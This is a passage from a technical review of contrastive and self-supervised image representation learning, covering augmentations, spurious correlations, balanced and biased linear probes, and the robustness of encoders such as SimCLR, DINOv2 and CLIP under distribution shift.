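| Photographs only | 86.2 | 84.5 | – | – |
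| With shapes | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With digits | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| With letters | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

With digits, the viewmaker improved recognition of both the photograph and the digit it had been obscuring. The standard augmentations did better on plain photographs, so the viewmaker's augmentations were not simply better in general. With letters, the viewmaker improved recognition of the letter but worsened recognition of the object.

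Under the 2021 theorem, a digit that can change between views counts as style, and an encoder that perfectly minimised the loss would discard it. The trained encoder kept it, probably in part because the probe was applied to a layer before the projection head and because training stops short of a perfect minimum.

Tamkin and colleagues also prove a version of the effect for a linear encoder. If one feature is already partly learned, adding noise to it makes the next gradient descent step improve the other features more, provided that those features are not yet well learned and the weights are small. InfoNCE's gradient helps explain why. When an easy feature gives the true partner a probability close to 1, the gradient almost vanishes for every feature. Adding noise to the easy feature lowers that probability, which keeps the gradient from vanishing.

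The theorem does not cover deep networks. All four datasets, including one made of sounds, were artificial mixtures, and the tests used the same kind of mixture as the training data. The results show that destroying a feature some of the time can reduce feature suppression, but not what happens when the relation between digit and object changes.

### Training with few hand-designed augmentations

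Engineers may be able to leave out most augmentations if large collections of photographs already contain enough variety. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) tested this with DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also hides image patches and trains the network to predict their representations.

They compared four ways of making views. The original recipe crops, resizes, flips, blurs and recolours each view separately. The shared recipe crops each view separately but gives all views of a photograph the same colour and blur settings, which keeps the extra variety without training the encoder to ignore colour. The third recipe only crops and resizes, and the fourth crops without random resizing. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe on a large network trained on 142 million images.

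| Views | ImageNet | ImageNet, without hidden patches | iNaturalist species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 84.4 | 84.0 | 73.6 |
| Shared colour and blur | 84.0 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 82.6 | 71.1 |
| Crop only | 83.4 | 82.1 | 71.4 |

Cropping alone came within 1.0 point of the full recipe on ImageNet, or within 1.9 points without the hidden patches. By contrast, SimCLR had lost 27.6 points in earlier work when trained on ImageNet with only crops and resizing. In the species column, accuracy fell by about 2 points, which is surprising because removing the colour changes should have preserved evidence about plumage and petals. Either the full recipe discarded little of the colour this task needed, or its other benefits outweighed the loss.

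Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations matter mainly because they artificially enlarge the training set. The shared recipe scored 1.3 points below the original when trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, and 0.4 points below when trained on the 142 million. On the smaller collection, removing the colour changes altogether reduced performance much more than sharing them did. Sharing the settings removed the direct pressure towards colour invariance, but the resulting encoder was only slightly less invariant than the original, with an average similarity between augmented views of 0.64 compared with 0.69.

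Tuning explains part of the apparent need for augmentation. When trained on ImageNet, the crop-and-resize recipe reached 49.6% with settings chosen for large datasets and 78.7% with settings chosen for ImageNet's size.

On five of six datasets of satellite images and chest X-rays, cropping alone did better than the full recipe. The largest gain was 2.5 points, on one of the X-ray datasets. Moutakanni and colleagues trained a new classifier for each dataset, so the results measure transfer to new domains, not how well an already trained classifier would work if the images changed.

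Masked prediction can work without matching pairs. The masked autoencoder, MAE, hides patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels, while I-JEPA predicts their representations. Neither is trained to give a red and a blue version of a car the same output, so neither training objective directly favours discarding colour. In Moutakanni and colleagues' comparison, linear probes on ImageNet scored 78.0% with MAE and 79.3% with I-JEPA, against 84.0% with DINOv2 using only crops, which was trained on a larger dataset. I-JEPA scored 71.3% when trained on that larger dataset, so the amount of data does not explain the whole gap.

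Masked prediction encourages an encoder to keep whatever helps predict the hidden part of an image, rather than what stays the same across augmentations. The visible half of a cow helps predict the other half, but the grass around a hidden patch also helps predict more grass. Masked prediction can therefore avoid losing colour through augmentation and still retain spurious background features.

Recent work extends prediction from hidden patches to sequences and actions. *seq-JEPA* (2025) is designed to learn invariant and equivariant representations in one predictive model, and *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a predictive model directly from pixels.

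Many projects still use the older recipes. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) trains DINO on microscope images with crops, flips, blur and changes of brightness and contrast. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) applies DINO's ImageNet augmentations, including colour distortion, to a million street-view photographs. That dataset is about the size of ImageNet, where Moutakanni and colleagues found that removing the augmentations still clearly hurt performance.

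## How do contrastive representations fare under distribution shift?

A wrong answer on a new photograph can mean either that the encoder discarded the causal factor or that the classifier does not use it. To distinguish these faults, researchers train two linear probes on the same frozen encoder, one on labels that correlate with the spurious factor and the other on labels that do not.

### Two probes on one encoder

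Photographs of cows and camels on grass and sand fall into four groups, one for each pairing of animal and ground. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average accuracy can be misleading because cows on sand may be so rare that a classifier can get them all wrong and still score well.

In the earlier example of blurred animals on clear ground, the ground matched the animal 90% of the time, and the apparent shape suggested the right animal 70% of the time. A *biased probe*, trained on those photographs, is most accurate if it follows the ground whenever the two clues disagree. A *balanced probe*, trained on equal numbers of photographs from all four groups, can't improve its accuracy by using the ground.

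| What the encoder holds | Biased probe, average | Biased probe, worst group | Balanced probe, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground only | 90% | 0% | at most 50% |
| Ground and shape | 90% | 0% | 70% |

The biased probe gives the same results for both encoders, and only the balanced probe reveals that one of them still holds the shape.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, use two probes to split a drop in accuracy into two parts. Let $c$ be a probe trained on the original data and $c'$ a probe trained on the shifted data. If $A$ is accuracy on the original data and $A'$ is accuracy on the shifted data, then

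$$A(c) - A'(c) = \underbrace{\big[A'(c') - A'(c)\big]}_{\text{recovered by retraining the probe}} + \underbrace{\big[A(c) - A'(c')\big]}_{\text{what remains}}$$

If the shifted data contain all four groups in equal numbers, the biased probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% with either encoder. Retraining the probe recovers 20 of those 40 points if the encoder encodes the shape and none if it doesn't. The other 20 points stay lost even in the first case because the shape is hard to make out in these photographs, so the drop that remains after retraining doesn't measure only what the encoder lost.

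A high score from a balanced probe on new photographs is strong evidence that the representation kept the information, since the probe cannot get it from the ground. The main caveat is that the probe may rely on another cue that the researchers did not balance, such as a fence that usually appears with cows.

A low score is weaker evidence of loss. The encoder may encode the shape in a form that no linear probe can decode, or the probe may have had too few examples. In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, so a balanced subset would contain only 224. The score also depends on how the probe is fitted. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. Penalising large probe weights raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1%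 to 77.5% without changing the encoder.

### Retraining only the last layer

Networks trained with labels often encode a causal factor but barely use it in their predictions. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds appear on a matching background. The network's accuracy was 98.1% on average but 74.9% on the worst group. They then retrained only the final linear layer on a small balanced set, a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). This raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for GroupDRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

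In a second test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on data in which every bird had a matching background, and it scored only 38.4% on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the network scored 94% without retraining. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background outweighed that information in its predictions.

The representation does not always keep the causal factor. In another experiment, each picture had a simple handwritten digit in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half, and the two matched perfectly during training. A balanced probe could still recover the bottom half well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the training data included a few mismatched pictures, the probe could also recover the cars and trucks.

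In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR, which retrains only the last layer, to examine methods designed for robustness. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and GroupDRO scored 90.6%. After DFR, ordinary training scored 91.1% and GroupDRO 90.0%. GroupDRO had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features, which were no better than those from ordinary training.

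However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that the retrained classifier can still be susceptible to spurious features. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that the alternative, deleting the spurious feature from a frozen representation, is difficult even when one knows exactly what the feature is.

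### Contrastive and supervised training on the same data

Shi and colleagues compared training methods on four datasets, keeping the network and augmentations the same within each one. In the first, each picture combines a handwritten 0 with a car or a 1 with a plane. The second contains coloured shapes, with one colour for each shape. The third, Camelyon17, contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the fourth, FMoW, contains satellite images from several continents. They also made versions of the two real datasets in which the hospital or region is as strongly correlated with the label as the data allow.

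They trained each encoder on the original data and the probe on a small amount of shifted data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, measured on the worst region for FMoW.

| What the probe predicts | SimCLR | SimSiam | BYOL | Autoencoders (average) | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane | 85.8 | 87.8 | 84.8 | 79.9 | 51.5 |
| Shape | 87.8 | 69.2 | 91.1 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Tumour (Camelyon17) | 92.7 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
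| Tumour, strongest correlation | 85.8 | 82.1 | 74.8 | 83.1 | 73.4 |
| Land use (FMoW) | 29.9 | 27.8 | 31.3 | 22.8 | 35.6 |
| Land use, strongest correlation | 26.3 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 18.3 | 25.7 |

The first two rows strongly favour contrastive and related methods. With cars and planes, the supervised encoder did little better than guessing. A biased probe scored about 50% on the shifted pictures with either SimCLR or the supervised encoder, so it would have hidden the difference between them.

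The perfect correlation explains much of this gap. If every 0 comes with a car, a supervised network can label all its training data from the digit and does not need to learn cars. A contrastive encoder has to tell individual pictures apart, and a coarse clue is not enough for that. With three colours for three shapes, for example, colour supplies only about 1.6 bits, far fewer than the 15 bits that made SimCLR ignore CIFAR-10 photographs entirely. When Shi and colleagues weakened the correlation between colour and shape, the supervised encoder did about as well as the contrastive ones.

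The real datasets give no consistent ranking. SimCLR led on tissue scans and the supervised encoder led on satellite images, until the correlation was made as strong as possible. Shi and colleagues stress that the unsupervised encoders lost less accuracy under shift. On FMoW, the drop that remained after retraining the probe averaged 9.1 points for the three self-supervised methods and 37.7 for supervised training. But the supervised encoder was still the most accurate on the new images. The autoencoders had the smallest drop, 5.0 points, and the lowest accuracy, so a small drop can mean that an encoder was poor to begin with.

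These results are compatible with Robinson and colleagues' finding that contrastive encoders suppress features, because the two studies made different comparisons. Robinson and colleagues compared features within contrastive encoders, whereas Shi and colleagues compared contrastive encoders with supervised ones. In Shi and colleagues' experiments too, every contrastive encoder represented colour perfectly and shape less well. Shi and colleagues attribute the apparent disagreement to Robinson and colleagues' failure to allow for bias in the probe, but this does not explain the results on Trifeature. That dataset contains every combination of colour, shape and texture, so a probe for shape has no reason to rely on colour.

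### When the comparison favours labels

Hamidieh and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about self-supervised learning, even though they also used balanced probes. In their main experiments, they trained encoders from random weights on the biased datasets. They then tested a CLIP encoder and encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | SimCLR, from scratch | Supervised, from scratch | SimCLR, ImageNet | Supervised, ImageNet | CLIP |
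|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 76.7 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 87.2 |
| Coloured digits | 81.7 | 94.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 45.5 | 83.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| Waterbirds | 43.8 | 41.1 | 78.8 | 84.3 | 81.1 |

Among the encoders trained from scratch, supervised training did better on every dataset except Waterbirds. Two differences from Shi and colleagues' experiments help explain why. The correlations were imperfect, so the supervised network learned from the labels of exceptions, such as a cat outdoors, to rely on the animal. Hamidieh and colleagues also left out colour distortion, so the two views of a coloured digit always had the same colour.

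The low scores on Waterbirds and MetaShift are poor evidence that a spurious factor suppressed a causal one. SimCLR's *average* accuracy was 47.5% on Waterbirds and 55.1% on MetaShift, where guessing gives 50%. It seems to have learned almost nothing about the animals on any background from such small datasets. On coloured digits its average was 82.5%, less than a point above its worst group, so the shortfall there was also spread across groups.

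Hamidieh and colleagues propose that augmentations favour the spurious factor. After a heavy crop, a landbird at sea may look more like a waterbird at sea than like a landbird in a forest. They estimated this effect by training classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and testing them on augmented images. On Waterbirds, the classifiers confused different kinds of bird on the same background 25.3% of the time, and the same kind of bird on different backgrounds 11.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' argument about overlapping views implies that alignment should then group images by background. But in Hamidieh and colleagues' proof, the representation keeps both features and gives the background more weight. This could cause a probe trained on biased data to rely on the background, but it does not explain why a probe trained on balanced data should fail.

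### Objective, data and scale

The results in the same table depend heavily on the pretraining data. Pretraining SimCLR on ImageNet instead of Waterbirds raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 35 points, although the encoder was also larger. With ImageNet pretraining, switching from SimCLR to supervised training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only 5.5 points and lowered it on CelebA by 7.8.

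Izmailov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a ResNet-50 from different starting weights on each target dataset and then applying DFR. The starting weights were either random or pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, Barlow Twins, DINO or labels. Supervised pretraining did best, with the self-supervised methods close behind, while random initialisation was far behind on Waterbirds and satellite images. Because the training on the target datasets used labels, this experiment measures how good a starting point each objective provides, not what its frozen representation contains.

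They also warn against using Waterbirds to compare feature-learning methods. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group once they fitted its last layer on balanced data. ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached 94.0% when its encoder wasn't trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when it was. ImageNet-22k includes many of the same bird species, so a high score may show only that the encoder was pretrained on images of them.

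This sensitivity to the set-up makes scores from different papers hard to compare. SimCLR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 19.2% in Qiang, Wang and colleagues' tests of batch sampling and 78.8% in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests of ImageNet encoders. ReLIC outperformed SimCLR on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, but these benchmarks test a different kind of shift. They change how the pictures look without reversing a known link between background and label.

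### Pretraining without group labels

Balancing the groups during pretraining worked unreliably when Hamidieh and colleagues tried it. Showing the rare groups more often raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured lines. Balancing also requires labels, which contrastive learning is meant to do without.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, look for the rare cases without labels. They found that the two views of an image become similar more slowly during training if the image goes against the correlation. Their method, LA-SSL, keeps a running average $s_i$ of the similarity between the views of image $i$ and samples the image in proportion to

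$$\max\big(0,\; s^* - \gamma(s_i - s^*)\big)$$

where $s^*$ is a threshold and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours slow images. If $s^* = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 2$, an image with similarity 0.4 gets a weight of 1.0, one with 0.8 gets 0.2, and one with 0.9 gets none.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs in which 95% of the images in each class had the same type of damage, such as a particular kind of noise. On a test set without this link, the method raised accuracy from 44.1% to 48.0% with SimCLR and from 52.8% to 54.7% with DINO. When the link held for 99.5% of the training images, SimCLR improved only from 23.0% to 24.2%. They also trained the probe on the biased data, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the encoder. The method would also favour images that are slow to learn because they are blurred or mislabelled by their context.

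Their analysis also suggests why a biased probe so easily learns the spurious factor. As the correlation got stronger, more of the variation in the representation lay along a few directions. Gradient descent fits a probe along high-variance directions first, so the probe can come to rely on the spurious factor before it makes much use of a causal factor that varies less.

Hamidieh and colleagues' remedy, LateTVG, modifies the encoder. It processes one view with the normal encoder and the other with a pruned copy, in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero. The alignment loss then trains the two outputs to agree. The idea is that pruning harms rare cases most, so the loss gives them more weight.

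With SimSiam, Hamidieh and colleagues report that LateTVG raised worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 42.3% to 79.6%. But they give its average accuracy as 70.1%, and a model's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed its average, so the two figures probably come from different settings. Averaged over the five best settings, which is more informative, worst-group accuracy rose to 60.3% on MetaShift, from 43.4% to 54.6% on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines, and from 77.5% to 81.8% on CelebA, but fell from 80.7% to 77.2% on coloured digits. Pretraining used no group labels, but choosing the best settings by worst-group accuracy required them.

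### Correcting the representation at inference

If the encoder still holds the causal factor, it may be possible to correct its output without retraining it. Yang, Li and Chen (2023), in *Stable and Causal Inference for Discriminative Self-supervised Deep Visual Representations*, propose two ways to do this. The more practical one, stable inference mapping, uses pairs of pictures that differ in a factor the encoder did not see vary in that way during training. If $x$ is the familiar picture and $\tilde{x}$ the shifted one, they train a linear layer $\ell$ so that

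$$\ell(f(\tilde{x})) \approx f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$$

The classifier then receives $f(x) + \ell(f(x))$ for every picture, whether or not it has shifted.

They tested the method on Causal3DIdent with a ResNet-18, leaving extreme values of factors such as rotation and hue out of training. For each test picture, they changed one factor to an unseen value, found the five closest rendered scenes, and recorded the worst result. The accuracy of naming the object was:

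| Encoder | Familiar pictures | Shifted pictures | Shifted pictures, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MoCo | 99.2% | 80.0% | 84.9% |
| BYOL | 99.6% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| SimSiam | 99.8% | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 99.1% | 81.8% | 86.2% |

The correction recovered about a third of the accuracy SimCLR had lost, without reducing its accuracy on familiar pictures. It helped much less on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects at unusual angles and in unusual settings. After Yang and colleagues trained the linear layer on synthetic pictures that varied an object's background, position, rotation or texture, SimCLR's accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 10.1% to at most 12.8%. The main results do not compare the correction with the natural alternative, a probe retrained on the same synthetic pictures.

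Their other method keeps only the dimensions of the representation that contribute most to the correct class. Finding them requires the correct class and a familiar version of the same picture, so the method is more useful for diagnosis than for deployment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are hard to apply in realistic settings.

Their theory also has a gap. They argue that the encoder applies an orthogonal matrix $A$ to the true latent factors, and that $A\,\delta z = 0$ for any change $\delta z$ that the augmentations make. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so both claims can hold only if the augmentations leave the latent factors unchanged. The correction does not depend on this argument, since it is an ordinary regression from one set of representations to another.

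### How current large encoders do

The most direct recent evidence comes from *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026), which tests frozen vision transformers on several datasets with misleading backgrounds. DINOv2, which trains without negative pairs, comes in a small version with 21 million parameters and a giant one with 1.1 billion. The paper uses both biased and balanced probes. It also tests OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, without a probe, by comparing each picture with texts such as "a photo of a dog".

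Spawrious consists of generated pictures of dogs, with backgrounds that change between training and test. In the two MetaShift datasets, the test settings never appear in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on the worst of eight classes.

| Encoder and classifier | Spawrious, harder version | Waterbirds | MetaShift, cats and dogs | MetaShift, eight animals |
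|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small, biased probe | 25.0 | 72.7 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| DINOv2 small, balanced probe | 49.9 | 90.4 | 54.5 | 72.0 |
| DINOv2 giant, biased probe | 52.4 | 92.8 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| DINOv2 giant, balanced probe | 73.9 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| OpenCLIP, text labels | 82.1 | 46.9 | 88.8 | 58.8 |

On Spawrious, balancing the probe added more than 20 points for both sizes of DINOv2, so the encoders had already captured much of the information that the unbalanced probe left unused. The larger encoder did better throughout, and the objective cannot explain the difference because both encoders belong to the same family. On cats and dogs, balancing slightly lowered accuracy, possibly because equalising the known settings does little to prepare a probe for new ones.

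OpenCLIP's 46.9% on Waterbirds does not show that its encoder lacks information about birds, because OpenCLIP had no labelled examples to learn from and its score depended on how well the words "landbird" and "waterbird" matched the pictures. An older and smaller CLIP encoder reached 81.1% with Hamidieh and colleagues' balanced probe. On cats and dogs, whose names are common in captions, OpenCLIP scored higher than every DINOv2 probe in the table.

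Larger encoders did not focus better on the object. The small version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, placed 76.7% of its final-layer attention inside the box around the bird, compared with 57.7% for the version with 6.7 billion parameters. Rammohan and colleagues therefore used a small model to choose where to crop and a large one to represent the crops, without group labels. Compared with a biased probe on full images, this raised the giant DINOv2's score from 52.4% to 64.6% on Spawrious and from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds. On the eight animals, the score fell from 75.9% to 70.8%, perhaps because the crops cut away parts of the animal.

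Other evaluations also favour the DINO family, with some qualifications. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three models with the same architecture and found that DINO relied least on regions outside the object. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that simply fine-tuning DINOv2 outperformed earlier robustness methods on MetaShift and Waterbirds, while the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet did not. DINOv2 was pretrained on far more data, so its objective may not explain the gain. The paper also tested DINOv2 on naming bird species, which requires finer detail than telling landbirds from waterbirds. Its accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary photographs to 68.4% when the backgrounds changed.

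*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) includes MoCo-v3, a purely contrastive encoder, but trains each classifier on a single image per class. When these images were synthetic and optimised for this purpose, DINOv2 scored 80.8% on Spawrious, CLIP 43.1% and MoCo-v3 32.7%. On Waterbirds, the scores were closer, at 82.1%, 77.9% and 77.8% respectively. But about 77.8% of the photographs in the standard Waterbirds test set show landbirds, so always answering "landbird" would score as well as MoCo-v3. With so little training data, a low score is weak evidence of what an encoder has lost.

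Newer models have also improved on broader shifts. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear probes trained on ImageNet scored about 10 points higher on ImageNet-R and 13 points higher on ObjectNet with its features than with DINOv2's. On ObjectNet, the best models trained on image–text pairs, SigLIP 2 and PE, outperformed the strongest supervised model. These comparisons do not hold data and model size constant or use balanced probes, so they do not show what caused the improvement.

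An encoder's errors on images with unusual backgrounds may have causes other than the background. CounterAnimals, a benchmark that compares photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, seemed to show that CLIP models depend on the surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examines the errors by masking parts of the images and attributes them largely to other factors, such as viewpoint, animal size and confusion between similar species. It introduces COVAR, a benchmark that varies these factors systematically, and uses it to test 18 versions of CLIP.
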